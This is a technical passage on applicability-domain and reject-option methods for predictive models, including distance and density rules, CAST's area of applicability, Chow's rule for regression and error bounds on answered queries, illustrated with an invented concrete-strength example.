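| Measure and invented threshold | 18 days | 29 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range or convex hull: 7 to 28 days | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Leverage: at most 0.06 | 0.010, answer | 0.022, answer | 10.96, refuse |
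| Distance to the nearest training specimen: at most 3 days | 10, refuse | 1, answer | 337, refuse |
| Kernel density, with kernels reaching 3 days: above zero | 0, refuse | 89% of the peak, answer | 0, refuse |

Every measure rejects the year-old specimen. The measures give different results for the 18-day specimen, which falls in a gap in the training data, and the 29-day specimen, which is one day past the edge of the training range.

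### Ranges, hulls and leverage

The simplest rule stores the smallest and largest training value of each input and refuses any query with a value outside that range. It takes almost no computation, and an engineer can understand a refusal at once. But it ignores gaps within the range, and it checks each input separately. If the training mixes with a lot of cement always had little water, a mix with a lot of both would pass. A single training specimen with its age mistyped as 400 days would stretch the age range enough to let in year-old specimens.

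The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. A query lies inside it exactly when it is a weighted average of training points, with no negative weights. The hull excludes the unseen combination of cement and water, but it can still include regions with no training points. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training points arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle.

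Leverage comes from linear regression. Let x be the query's inputs, with a 1 added for the intercept, and let X be the matrix with one such row for each training case. The leverage is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

If the noise has variance σ², errors in the fitted coefficients add σ²h to the variance of the prediction, where h is the query's leverage. The average leverage of the training cases is p/n, for p coefficients and n cases, and chemists often refuse queries with leverage above 3p/n. With one input, the formula for h becomes 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where x̄ is the mean of the training values. In the cut-down example, the mean age is 17.5 days, the sum of squares is 11,025 and the threshold is 3 × 2/100 = 0.06.

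The 18-day specimen therefore has almost the lowest leverage possible, even though no training specimen is less than 10 days from it. This is correct for a straight-line model, because the data determine the line best near the mean. But a random forest or neural network isn't limited to a straight line, so leverage can't show whether its predictions between 7 and 28 days are accurate.

### Why ordinary queries fall outside the hull

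Another problem with the hull is that it excludes more typical queries as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the d inputs are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. A typical query then lies about √d from the centre, because its squared distance is a sum of d terms that average 1. Along the line from the centre towards the query, the training cases' positions also follow a standard normal distribution, and the largest of 1,000 such positions is usually a little above 3. If √d exceeds that largest position, a query at that distance lies outside the hull.

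With 100 inputs, the query is at a distance of 10 along that line. No training case lies nearly that far in the same direction, so the query is outside the hull even though it comes from the same source as the training data. The builder would need about 10²³ training cases to expect one that far out. Even with eight inputs, the typical distance is 2.8, and many ordinary queries fall outside the hull of 1,000 cases.

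Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun found in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall inside the hull of the training set. Image classifiers still work well on such samples, so being outside the hull doesn't reliably indicate a bad prediction. A model with hundreds of inputs would refuse nearly every query if it used a hull rule. Schultz and colleagues describe an earlier method that compresses the inputs to five dimensions before drawing a hull, but compression doesn't remove the gaps inside the hull.

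### Nearest neighbours and density

The distance from a query to the nearest training case can be large both in a gap within the training data and beyond its edge, so the same limit on distance applies to both. Model builders usually divide each input by its standard deviation to put the inputs on a common scale, because 10 days of age and 10 kg of cement are not comparable.

Irrelevant inputs are harder to handle. Suppose the plant records 50 variables that have no effect on strength, such as the delivery truck's number. For a typical pair of specimens, each of these adds about 2 to the squared distance after scaling, or 100 in total, so two specimens that match on everything relevant are still about 10 apart. If they also differ by three standard deviations in age, the distance rises only to about 10.4, so the age difference barely affects it.

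A nearest-neighbour rule also gives the same score to a query beside one stray training case and a query in the middle of a crowd. Kernel density estimation separates the two. It places a small bump, the kernel, on each training case and adds up the heights of the bumps at the query. The builder has to choose the width of the bumps, the bandwidth. If it is too narrow, every new case looks isolated, and if it is too wide, the gaps fill in. (A builder who also estimates the density of the queries can use the ratio of the two densities to reweight calibration cases, but a distance rule needs only the training density.)

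All of these measures assume that the inputs are columns in a table. The pixel-by-pixel distance between two photographs means very little. Schultz and colleagues suggest applying their density method to a neural network's internal representation of such data, but they have not tested this.

### The area of applicability

One complete procedure comes from environmental mapping, where researchers train models on field samples and then predict for a whole continent. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, point to a global map of soil nematodes that covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although the model had no training data from either. They define a model's *area of applicability* as the area where the training data enabled it to learn the relationships and where its cross-validation performance holds on average. (In cross-validation, the builder divides the data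 into parts called folds and tests on each fold a model trained on the others.) The procedure also works on data without a map:

1. Standardise each input by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation.
2. Multiply each input by its importance in the trained model. One common measure of importance is how much the squared error rises when someone shuffles that input's values.
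3. Find the distance from the query to the nearest training case, and divide it by the average distance between all pairs of training cases. The result is the *dissimilarity index*. It is 0 for an exact match, and above 1 if the nearest training case is further away than an average pair are from each other.
4. Calculate the same index for every training case, ignoring the other cases in its own fold.
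5. Take the 75th percentile of these training values, and add 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Refuse any query with an index above this cut-off.

The last step is the usual rule for marking outliers on a box plot. In the invented example, if the lower and upper quartiles of the training indices are 0.2 and 0.4, the cut-off is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7. If the year-old specimen's index is 1.3, the system refuses it.

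The truck numbers get an importance weight near zero, so they barely affect the distance. But the model can learn an input's importance only from the variation in its training data. If all the training specimens were 27 or 28 days old, age would hardly affect the model's errors and would get almost no weight, so a year-old specimen could count as close to the training data.

The software's tutorial, *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, 2026), shows a similar problem. It simulates an outcome from six climate variables and trains a random forest on 20 sites. Two of the six, both measures of rainfall, are in the formula for the outcome but receive a weight of zero, probably because they contributed little at the sampled sites. Unusual values of those two variables at a new site therefore do not raise the index. A builder who knows that an input matters physically should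 set its weight by hand, which the software allows, or add a range check on it.

### The rule in the current software

Meyer and others maintain the method in CAST, a package for the R programming language. Its source file *R/trainDI.R* (Meyer, Ludwig and Schumacher, 2024) calculates the cut-off as in step 5, then caps it at the largest training index. In the invented example, the cut-off is therefore 0.7 only if at least one training specimen has an index of 0.7 or more.

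According to a comment in the code, earlier versions set the cut-off at the largest training index that was not an outlier. If that index was 0.64, those versions would have refused a query at 0.68, which the newer code accepts. The change log in R-universe's *NEWS* lists adjustments to the threshold in versions 0.5.0, 0.7.1 and 0.9.0, and none from then until 1.1.0. The manual for version 1.1.1, *'caret' Applications for Spatial-Temporal Models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2026), still describes the cut-off as the "(outlier-removed) maximum" of the training indices, which fits both the old and the new code. R Project (2026) was testing version 1.1.2 by September. Reports of a cut-off from CAST should include the version number.

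Under the box-plot rule, the share of familiar cases the system refuses depends on how the training indices are distributed. About 0.35% of them would exceed the cut-off if they followed a normal distribution, and 4.8% if they followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. A builder who needs to keep refusals of ordinary queries below a stated rate can set the cut-off at a chosen percentile instead.

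The original rule, in the preprint of *Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020), put the cut-off at the 95th percentile, after a comparison of six percentiles on simulated outcomes. Meyer and Pebesma generated 81 outcomes from real European climate data, sampled each at 25 to 100 random sites, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 972 tests. Because the outcomes were simulated, they knew the true error everywhere. With the 95th percentile, the error inside the cut-off differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average.

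In one of these tests, on an outcome between 0 and 1, the typical error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it, compared with 0.08 in cross-validation. The dissimilarity index correlated with the true error at 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The disagreement among the forest's trees, a common measure of uncertainty, followed a quite different pattern from the error. Similarly, in the engineering benchmark, the widths of tree-based intervals barely tracked the errors.

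Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that the simulations favoured the method. The outcomes were clean functions of the inputs, so unfamiliar inputs were the main source of error. The index would predict errors less well if the outcomes were noisier.

### How the folds move the cut-off

The cut-off in step 4 depends on how the builder divides the data for cross-validation. Suppose the concrete training set contains several specimens from each pour. If the builder assigns specimens to folds at random, almost every specimen will have a very similar one in another fold. The quartiles of the indices might then be 0.02 and 0.05, which puts the cut-off at 0.095, and the system would refuse most specimens from new pours. If the builder keeps each pour in one fold, the quartiles might be 0.2 and 0.4, as in the earlier example.

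Neither cut-off is wrong in itself. Random folds give a small error that holds in a small area, and grouped folds give a larger error that holds in a larger one. Meyer's tutorial shows both, using 75 simulated samples in 15 clusters:

| Folds | Cross-validation error | True error inside the area | True error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 921 | 1,365 | 3,960 |
| Whole clusters | 2,495 | 3,309 | 10,855 |

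Meyer describes the agreement between the first two columns of errors as high. The agreement is reasonable for such a small dataset, but the true error inside the area was 48% higher than the cross-validation error with random folds and 33% higher with whole clusters as folds, so the cross-validation error may not carry over exactly. The area did exclude the worst predictions, since errors outside it were about three times as large as those inside.

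Environmental modellers have disputed for years which cross-validation folds to use. Random folds make a model look more accurate than it is when its training sites are clustered. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a global map of nematodes that explained 46% of the variance under random cross-validation but 19% under spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole regions. Critics of spatial cross-validation reply that it can overstate the error by forcing the model to predict further from its data than it ever will in use. Linnenbrink and colleagues reproduced and extended a simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon and found that each side was right about some sampling designs.

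One proposal is to measure how far the real queries lie from their nearest training cases, then choose cross-validation folds that put the test cases at similar distances. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that tries many groupings of the data and keeps the one whose distances match best. The cut-off for refusal then reflects the distances expected in use.

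For the concrete plant, the match can only be partial, because no split of the training set produces a step from 28 days to a year. Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that making the folds more dissimilar raises the cut-off only as far as the dissimilarity within the training data allows.

### Learning the cut-off from held-out cases

The area of applicability sets its cut-off from distances alone. Schultz and colleagues instead set it by finding out where a model fails. They work with materials, and their measure of dissimilarity is

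d = 1 − (density at the query)/(highest density at any training case).

The distance d runs from 0 where the training data are densest to 1 where their density is zero. The method standardises the inputs and estimates density with the Epanechnikov kernel, a rounded bump that falls to zero one bandwidth from its centre. A d of 1 therefore means that no training case lies within a bandwidth of the query. Software chooses the bandwidth from distances between neighbouring points.

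To find a cut-off, they need both ordinary and unfamiliar held-out cases. Random five-fold cross-validation provides the ordinary ones. For the unfamiliar ones, they sort the data into two or three clusters of similar cases, train on all but one cluster and predict the one left out. They resample within the clusters to get more test cases. Each held-out case then has a distance d, a prediction and a true value.

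The next step is to label cases as in-domain or out-of-domain, and this requires a definition. Schultz and colleagues tried four:

- **Chemistry.** An expert judges whether the material resembles the training materials. A model trained on steels is out of its domain on copper alloys.
- **Single errors.** A case is in-domain if its error is smaller than the average distance of training outcomes from their mean. This is roughly the error of a model that always predicts the mean.
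- **Errors of groups.** They sort the cases by d into ten bins. A bin is in-domain if its root-mean-square error is smaller than the standard deviation of the outcomes.
- **Quality of uncertainty.** They divide each error in a bin by the model's stated uncertainty and compare the distribution of these ratios with a standard normal one. The bin is in-domain if the mismatch is smaller than for a model that always gives the mean and the overall standard deviation.

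The cut-off is the value of d that best reproduces the labels, as measured by the F1 score. *Precision* is the share of accepted cases that are in-domain, *recall* is the share of in-domain cases that the rule accepts, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

In a hypothetical test with 100 held-out specimens, 60 are in-domain. A rule accepts 50 specimens, 45 of them in-domain, so its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.82.

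Schultz and colleagues tested the method on four materials datasets and one synthetic one. For every definition except chemistry, they used four types of model, which gives 20 combinations of dataset and model.

| Definition of in-domain | Range of best F1 | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry (6 tests) | 0.71 to 1.00 | Near-perfect for steels, weakest for diffusion in metals |
| Single errors | 0.65 to 0.95 | Above 0.7 in 18 of 20 |
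| Errors of groups | 0.76 to 1.00 | Perfect in 16 of 20 |
| Quality of uncertainty | 0.00 to 1.00 | Above 0.7 in 11 of 20, perfect in 9 |

These scores look better than they are, because a rule that never refuses also scores well. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of cases that are in-domain. In the invented test this gives an F1 of 0.75, not far below the 0.82 of the rule that refused half the specimens. Never refusing scores above 0.7 whenever at least 54% of the cases are in-domain, which was true of 14 of the 20 single-error combinations. In seven of the 20, the cut-off chosen as best had a recall of 1.00 and a precision equal to the in-domain share, so it refused essentially nothing. Schultz and colleagues warn about this outcome and advise choosing another cut-off if it happens. They also report a measure that subtracts the score of a rule that never refuses. This measure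 was positive in all 20 single-error combinations, so d did carry some information about errors.

The perfect scores for groups of cases call for similar caution. With only ten bins ordered by d, the error only has to cross the line once to give a perfect score, and the same bins were used both to choose the cut-off and to grade it. The paper mentions possible overfitting.

The fourth definition matters most for a predictor that returns intervals, because it concerns where the stated uncertainty can still be trusted. Results under it depended heavily on the type of model. With random forests, d separated good bins from bad ones perfectly on all five datasets. With neural networks, it did so on one. In two combinations of model and dataset, d did worse than having no information.

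Maximising F1 also treats wrongly accepted and wrongly refused cases as comparable mistakes. They are not comparable for an engineer designing a slab, so a model builder may prefer to set the required precision first. On the diffusion data, with the chemical definition, the F1 cut-off was just below 1.00 and gave a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.80. To reach a precision of 0.95, Schultz and colleagues had to lower the cut-off to 0.45, which reduced the recall to 0.20. The model would then refuse four out of five acceptable materials, and these would go to a laboratory or a simulation. A model builder could also set the cut-off according to how serious each kind of mistake is.

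### Why a cut-off does not transfer

The same value of d means different things for different models. With 1,000 training cases and ten independent, normally distributed inputs, a perfect density estimate would give a typical familiar case a d of about 0.98, because the density falls quickly away from its peak. With one input, the typical d would be about 0.2. A cut-off of 0.97 could therefore make one model refuse most ordinary queries and another accept nearly every query. Each model needs its own cut-off, based on its own held-out cases.

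Density estimates also get worse as the number of inputs grows. Schultz and colleagues repeated one test with 25 to 1,000 inputs, and the F1 score was about 0.09 higher with 25 or 50 than with larger sets. That is a modest loss for a twentyfold or greater increase in inputs, though the result comes from a single dataset and type of model. They recommend using about 50 inputs or fewer.

The procedure can also fail when the data contain no unfamiliar cases to learn from. When Schultz and colleagues applied it to synthetic data with no distinct clusters, every held-out cluster lay close to the rest, and they could not find a sensible cut-off. A plant with only one recipe and a narrow range of ages would have the same difficulty. Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues have since added density-based guidance to public models of 33 material properties, described in *Machine Learning Materials Properties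 with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024). One of the models predicts the strength of concrete and is based on 1,030 specimens.

### Objections to distance rules

Schultz and colleagues concede that there is no universal definition of a model's domain, and in their experiments the best cut-off depended heavily on the definition. When they relabelled the synthetic data with the limit on single errors reduced to a quarter of the original, the best cut-off fell from 1.00 to 0.74. At one hundredth of the original limit, it fell to 0.27, and only 19% of the accepted cases met the stricter limit. The original limit is lenient for engineering. If concrete strengths differ from their mean by 13 MPa on average, a prediction that is wrong by 12 MPa counts as in-domain, although that error is twice the interval's 6 MPa margin.

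Meyer and Pebesma also accept that no single area produced by their method suits everyone, because users need different things. They propose estimating how the cross-validation error rises with the dissimilarity index, so that a user can set the largest acceptable error and read off the corresponding cut-off. Choosing that error is still a judgement, but it is expressed in units that an engineer can argue about. If a specification gives the cut-off without explaining how it was defined, readers can't see that judgement.

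A second objection is that distance only partly predicts error. In the engineering benchmark, split conformal prediction with boosted trees had the best interval score on old concrete, where a distance rule would have refused most or all of the specimens. A model can also predict poorly close to its training data. Meyer's tutorial includes a real dataset of soil moisture from 42 sensors, on which the model explained about 2% of the variance. The software still produced an area of applicability, inside which the model is as poor as its cross-validation results suggest.

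Defenders of the rule reply that it marks where evidence is lacking, which need not be where errors are large. Meyer and Pebesma say that a large index doesn't imply a large error, only that nobody has checked. I find this convincing for the year-old specimen, whose estimate may be excellent but has no data to support it.

The third objection has no full answer. Distances between inputs cannot reveal a change in how inputs relate to outputs, such as the one caused by the altered cement. A distance rule can also miss inputs that someone has crafted to resemble the training data.

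Linnenbrink and colleagues offer a partial remedy from mapping, which is to use geographic distance. When a model lacks an important input, a new region can look familiar in the recorded inputs but follow different relationships. Distance is still informative then, because places far apart tend to differ in unmeasured ways. Linnenbrink and colleagues also treat extrapolation as a matter of degree. They compare the distances between queries and their nearest training sites with the distances among the training sites. The larger the difference between the two distributions, the further the model has to extrapolate.

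At the concrete plant, the system's builders could use dates instead of a map to measure distance. The system would refuse a new specimen if too much time had passed since the most recent one with a known strength, even though the date is not an input to the model. This rule would eventually stop the system from making predictions based on the old cement. However, it would also refuse many specimens when nothing had changed, and it would miss every altered delivery that arrived before the time limit.

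## Refusing by expected error, and the trade-off with how often the model answers

A distance rule accepts any specimen that resembles the training data, including specimens whose strength the model predicts badly. For example, a new specimen of a mix that has always given scattered results lies close to many training cases, but the model's estimate may still be wrong by 10 MPa. A rule based on expected error refuses a query when the model's likely error would do more harm than a refusal.

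### Chow's rule for regression

Chow's original rule was for classification. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, derived the version for numerical predictions. Let λ be the cost of refusing one query, in the same units as squared error. The system pays λ if it refuses, and (y − f(x))² if it answers with f(x) and the true value turns out to be y. For a query with inputs x, the expected cost of answering is

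E[(y − f(x))² | x] = σ²(x) + (f*(x) − f(x))².

Here f*(x) is the average outcome for all cases with inputs x, and σ²(x), the conditional variance, is the average squared distance of those outcomes from f*(x). The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. Answering has a lower expected loss than refusing when the right-hand side is below λ. The best possible model has f = f*, which leaves only the variance, so it refuses when σ²(x) exceeds λ.

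Suppose a laboratory test costs the concrete plant as much as a squared error of 25 MPa². The model should then refuse when the predicted standard deviation exceeds √25 = 5 MPa. It answers for a mix with a standard deviation of 4 MPa, where the expected squared error is 16 MPa², and refuses for one with a standard deviation of 7 MPa, where the expected squared error is 49 MPa².

If the outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Refusing cases whose variance exceeds a limit therefore means refusing exactly those in which the two classes are too close to equally likely, as Chow's rule for classification does.

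The error of a real model also includes the second term, the squared systematic error, which a variance estimate can miss. A common way to estimate σ² is to train a second model to predict the squared errors of the first. If those errors come from held-out cases, the second model estimates the sum of both terms. Using errors from the training cases usually makes its estimates too low, because the first model was fitted to those cases.

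### Cost, answer rate or error limit

A known penalty for refusing sets the threshold directly, but builders often can't put a number on it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Fixing the penalty also doesn't limit the refusal rate, which Denis and colleagues warn can be arbitrarily high. The rule also needs correctly scaled standard deviations. If the model reports half the true value for every query, then with a limit of 5 MPa it will answer queries whose true standard deviation is as high as 10 MPa.

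The builder can instead fix the answer rate. If the plant's laboratory can test one specimen in five, the model can refuse 20% of queries. Denis and colleagues compute the predicted variance for a set of unlabelled queries and put the threshold at the 80th percentile. The percentile depends only on the queries' inputs, so nobody has to crush those specimens. With 1,000 unlabelled queries, the answer rate has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points around 80%. Decision trees often give many queries exactly the same predicted variance, so no threshold can separate them. Denis and colleagues therefore add a tiny random number to each predicted variance.

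This method uses only the order of the scores, so it works even if the model understates every standard deviation by half. But it doesn't guarantee any particular level of error. If all the plant's mixes are easy to predict, the model will still refuse 20% of them, even though its predictions would have been accurate, and if most are hard to predict, it will still answer many of them.

The remaining option is to limit the error among the answered queries. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes this method as maximising the answer rate under a limit on error, and the previous method as minimising error under a limit on refusals. An error limit requires labelled held-out cases, and the builder has to allow for chance variation in which cases were held out.

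### Bounding the error among answered queries

Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound applies to outcomes that either succeed or fail. For concrete, a failure could be an error of more than 6 MPa, the margin of the original interval. Suppose the model answers m held-out cases and fails on k of them. The upper bound b on the true failure rate is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures if the true rate is b, and δ is the risk the builder accepts that the bound is wrong. With no failures in 100 answers and δ = 5%, the equation reduces to (1 − b)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives b = 0.0295. A perfect record on 100 answers is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, at 95% confidence. A single failure raises the bound to 4.7%.

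The exact calculation is worth the extra work because it gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality, the simpler formula used in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026). Under Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed failure rate among n answers differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For 100 answers and 95% confidence, ε is almost 14 percentage points. Both bounds loosen as the model answers fewer queries. If it answers only 50 of the held-out cases and none of those answers fail, the exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8%.

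Builders usually try many thresholds and keep the best, which may have done well only by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the held-out cases by confidence and tests a threshold in the middle. It then moves to a stricter or looser threshold depending on whether the error bound met the limit, halving the range each time, which takes ten steps for 1,000 cases. To account for the repeated tests, the algorithm divides δ by the number of steps, so each bound uses 0.5% instead of 5%. With no errors in 100 answers, the bound on the error rate is then 5.2%.

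Their proof assumes each threshold is fixed in advance, but the search uses earlier errors to pick later thresholds. A strict guarantee would have to account for every threshold the search could have reached. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which applies the same bound to answers to math problems, describes two safer procedures. The builder can list the candidate thresholds beforehand and divide δ by their number. Alternatively, the builder can choose a threshold on one set of cases and compute the bound on another, without dividing δ.

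The original algorithm performed well on familiar data. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to a network that classified 93.5% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset correctly. They used about 5,000 labelled images to set the threshold, with δ = 0.1%, and about 5,000 others to test it. With a 1% limit on the error rate, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

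The binomial formula doesn't cover average squared error, because one very large error can outweigh thousands of small ones. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, bound the average of any loss with a known maximum and also guarantee a minimum answer rate. The plant could use this bound if it capped the squared error at, for example, 400 MPa². The bound loosens in proportion to 1/√π, where π is the minimum answer rate, while earlier bounds of this kind loosened in proportion to 1/π. At a minimum answer rate of 25%, the bound loosens by a factor of 2 instead of 4.

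### The curve of error against answer rate

The table shows four thresholds for an invented set of 1,000 held-out specimens, all at most 28 days old. In the last column, each answer counts as its squared error and each refusal counts as 25 MPa².

| Largest predicted standard deviation answered | Answer rate | Mean squared error of answers | Answers wrong by more than 6 MPa | 95% upper bound on that rate | Average cost per query |
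|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 MPa | 40% | 4.0 | 1 of 400 (0.3%) | 1.2% | 16.6 |
| 5 MPa | 80% | 7.0 | 23 of 800 (2.9%) | 4.1% | 10.6 |
| 8 MPa | 95% | 12.2 | 73 of 950 (7.7%) | 9.3% | 12.9 |
| No limit | 100% | 16.6 | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 11.7% | 16.6 |

Plotting the mean squared error against the answer rate for every possible threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The best threshold depends on which constraint the builder faces. With a cost of 25 per test, the limit of 5 MPa has the lowest cost, as Chow's rule predicts. If the laboratory can test only one specimen in 20, the builder has to accept the limit of 8 MPa. If at most 2% of answers may be wrong by more than 6 MPa, only the limit of 2 MPa qualifies. The model then refuses 60% of queries, so many that the system costs as much per query as one that never refuses.

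Each bound in the table assumes that the builder had settled on that threshold beforehand. A builder who chooses among the four after seeing the results should divide δ by four, which raises the bound for the 5 MPa limit from 4.1% to 4.5%. (Refusing the uncertain specimens also changes interval coverage, since the original margin of 6 MPa now contains the truth for 97% of the answered specimens instead of 90%.)

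When a builder chooses between neighbouring limits, the right comparison is between the refusal cost and the error on the queries that the looser limit adds. The average error over all answers can mislead. With the limit at 8 MPa, the mean squared error of the answers is 12.2, well below the cost of a laboratory test. But the 150 specimens that the model answers at 8 MPa and refuses at 5 have a mean squared error of 40, so testing them would be cheaper.

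To compare two scores over the whole curve, researchers use the area under it, which is the error averaged over all answer rates. This area also depends on how accurate the model is overall. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, remove that effect with a relative area:

(area − perfect area) / (random area − perfect area).

The perfect area comes from refusing the queries with the largest actual errors first, and the random area from refusing at random, which leaves the average error unchanged. A relative area of 0 means the score ranks errors perfectly, and 1 means it is no better than chance. If the concrete model's area is 6, the perfect area 2 and the random area 16.6, the relative area is (6 − 2)/(16.6 − 2), or 0.27. The measure gives equal weight to answer rates that nobody would use, such as 5%, where the average error is also calculated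 from very few cases. A builder who already knows the required answer rate should compare the errors at that rate.

### Results when builders add refusal to a trained model

Denis and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils. They trained on half the data, set the threshold on another 20% without using the labels, and tested on the rest. They repeated this 100 times. When a random forest refused half the test cases, its mean squared error on the others was about half what it was when it answered every case. The answer rates were close to their targets.

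A larger comparison found bigger differences between methods. Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023), in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, used 69 tables of data with between 100 and 100,000 rows. They trained boosted trees on 60% of each table, set the refusal threshold on 20% and tested on 20%, with five random repeats. The methods they compared included Denis and colleagues' "plug-in" rule, with a second model trained on the squared training errors. Pugnana and colleagues' own bootstrap method retrains the predictor on about √n random resamples of the training data, where n is the number of training cases. It uses the resulting predictions and errors to estimate the spread of possible outcomes for each query, and refuses when the spread is large. At a target answer rate of 50%, the bootstrap method reduced the mean squared error by about 45% on average,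 and the plug-in rule by about 11%.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because Pugnana and colleagues counted a method's improvement as zero if its answer rate fell more than five percentage points short of the target. The plug-in rule met the target in only about 41% of all tests, and in 9% of tests on datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows. Most other methods met it about 90% of the time.

Pugnana and colleagues blame overfitting. Boosted trees can fit their training cases so closely that the remaining errors carry little information about new cases. Overfitting explains why the plug-in rule refused the wrong queries, but probably not why it refused too many, because setting the threshold at a percentile of held-out scores gives roughly the right answer rate for any score without ties. Ties among the trees' predictions are a plausible cause of the extra refusals, and the small random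 numbers that Denis and colleagues add would break those ties.

The plug-in rule did much better in other conditions. With linear regression it ranked first, though not by a significant margin, and with random forests it did not differ significantly from the bootstrap. A variant that takes its errors from cross-validation instead of the training fit met the target answer rate about 90% of the time, even with boosted trees. A builder who wants a rule that needs little computation can therefore use the plug-in rule with an error model trained on held-out errors. All 69 comparisons used random splits, so they measure how well the rules sort cases similar to the training data.

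### When refusing more makes the answers worse

If the model answers a share a of all queries, then

overall error = a × (error of answered queries) + (1 − a) × (error of refused queries).

Refusing queries reduces the average error of the model's answers only if the refused queries have a larger error than average. If the score ranks errors badly, the builder pays for laboratory tests and gets worse answers.

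A forecasting experiment shows how this can happen. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) trained two neural networks to forecast monthly tourism figures six months ahead, and compared several scores for deciding which forecasts to withhold. They set each threshold on earlier forecasts and tested it on later ones. Their own score comes from a separate model, the metamodel, which uses features of a series' recent values, such as trend and seasonality, to predict how the next error will rank among that series' own errors. They trained the metamodel on a different collection of series, then adapted it using earlier tourism forecasts. The table gives results for one of the two networks, with error measured as a proportion of the size of the tourism figures.

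| Score, with a target of 40% refused | Average error of the forecasts kept |
|---|---|
| No refusals | 0.288 |
| Width of the prediction interval | 0.325 |
| Variance of recent errors | 0.329 |
| Variability of recent proportional errors | 0.228 |
| Metamodel | 0.215 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.172 |

Refusing the forecasts with the widest intervals raised the error by 13%. If the rule refused exactly 40%, the refused forecasts had an average error of about 0.23, so it was discarding some of the best ones. This is probably because interval width was measured in number of people, while the error was proportional. A destination with many visitors has wide intervals by that measure, but its proportional errors may be small. Refusing by the variability of recent proportional errors avoids this problem, and this simpler rule did almost as well as the metamodel here. The gap was larger on quarterly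 tourism data, where the metamodel reduced the error from 0.272 to 0.180 and the simpler rule reduced it to 0.236.

Jürgens and colleagues found that the score also has to match the loss in chemistry. Their model identifies a molecule from its mass spectrum in two steps. It predicts a "fingerprint" of 4,096 yes-or-no structural features, then ranks candidate molecules by how well they match it. The top candidate was correct for only 13% of the test spectra, so good refusals would be valuable. The relative area was 0.35 when the model refused by its uncertainty about the ranking, but 0.92, close to chance, when it refused by its uncertainty about the fingerprint. The model can still rank the right molecule first from an uncertain fingerprint if no other candidate comes close, and it can fail to do so from a confident one if several candidates fit. The fingerprint score became informative once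 they measured errors in the fingerprint.

*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) reports that wider intervals tended to have fewer of the misses that the interval score penalises, and that a gate trained to decide when to refuse did better on every dataset than refusing by width.

A poor variance model can also rank queries badly even when the units are right. On a dataset of 546 chemicals and their toxicity to fish, Denis and colleagues used support vector machines for both the prediction and the variance, and the error did not fall steadily as refusals rose. When they replaced only the variance model with a random forest, the error fell as expected.

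Rescaling the scores can't fix a bad ranking. Suppose the builder finds that all the predicted standard deviations are too small and doubles them. The queries stay in the same order, so the curve doesn't change, although a fixed limit of 5 MPa now falls at a different point on it. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, separates the gap between a classifier's actual curve and the perfect one into five sources of error. He explains why calibration alone can't remove the part due to ranking, and suggests methods that change the order of the scores.

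### Confident answers far from the data

The expected-error rule can fail on the year-old specimen, even when the cost of a test is set correctly, if the ensemble's variance is too low. The invented ensemble from earlier gave the specimen a total variance of 11, or a standard deviation of 3.3 MPa. This is well below the limit of 5 MPa, so under Chow's rule the model answers. Its estimate was 50 MPa and the true strength was 60 MPa, so the squared error was 100, four times the cost of a test.

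The other models have a similar problem. A tree-based variance model predicts the same standard deviation for the year-old specimen as for a 28-day specimen of the same mix, so the system answers both or neither. A second network trained on squared errors can predict almost any squared error for the year-old specimen, because that network is also extrapolating.

A Gaussian process is a partial exception. With a prior standard deviation of 15 MPa and the single training point from the earlier example, its predictive standard deviation rises above 5 MPa about a third of a length-scale from that point, so the variance limit works as a distance rule. Doubling the length-scale doubles the distance at which refusals begin.

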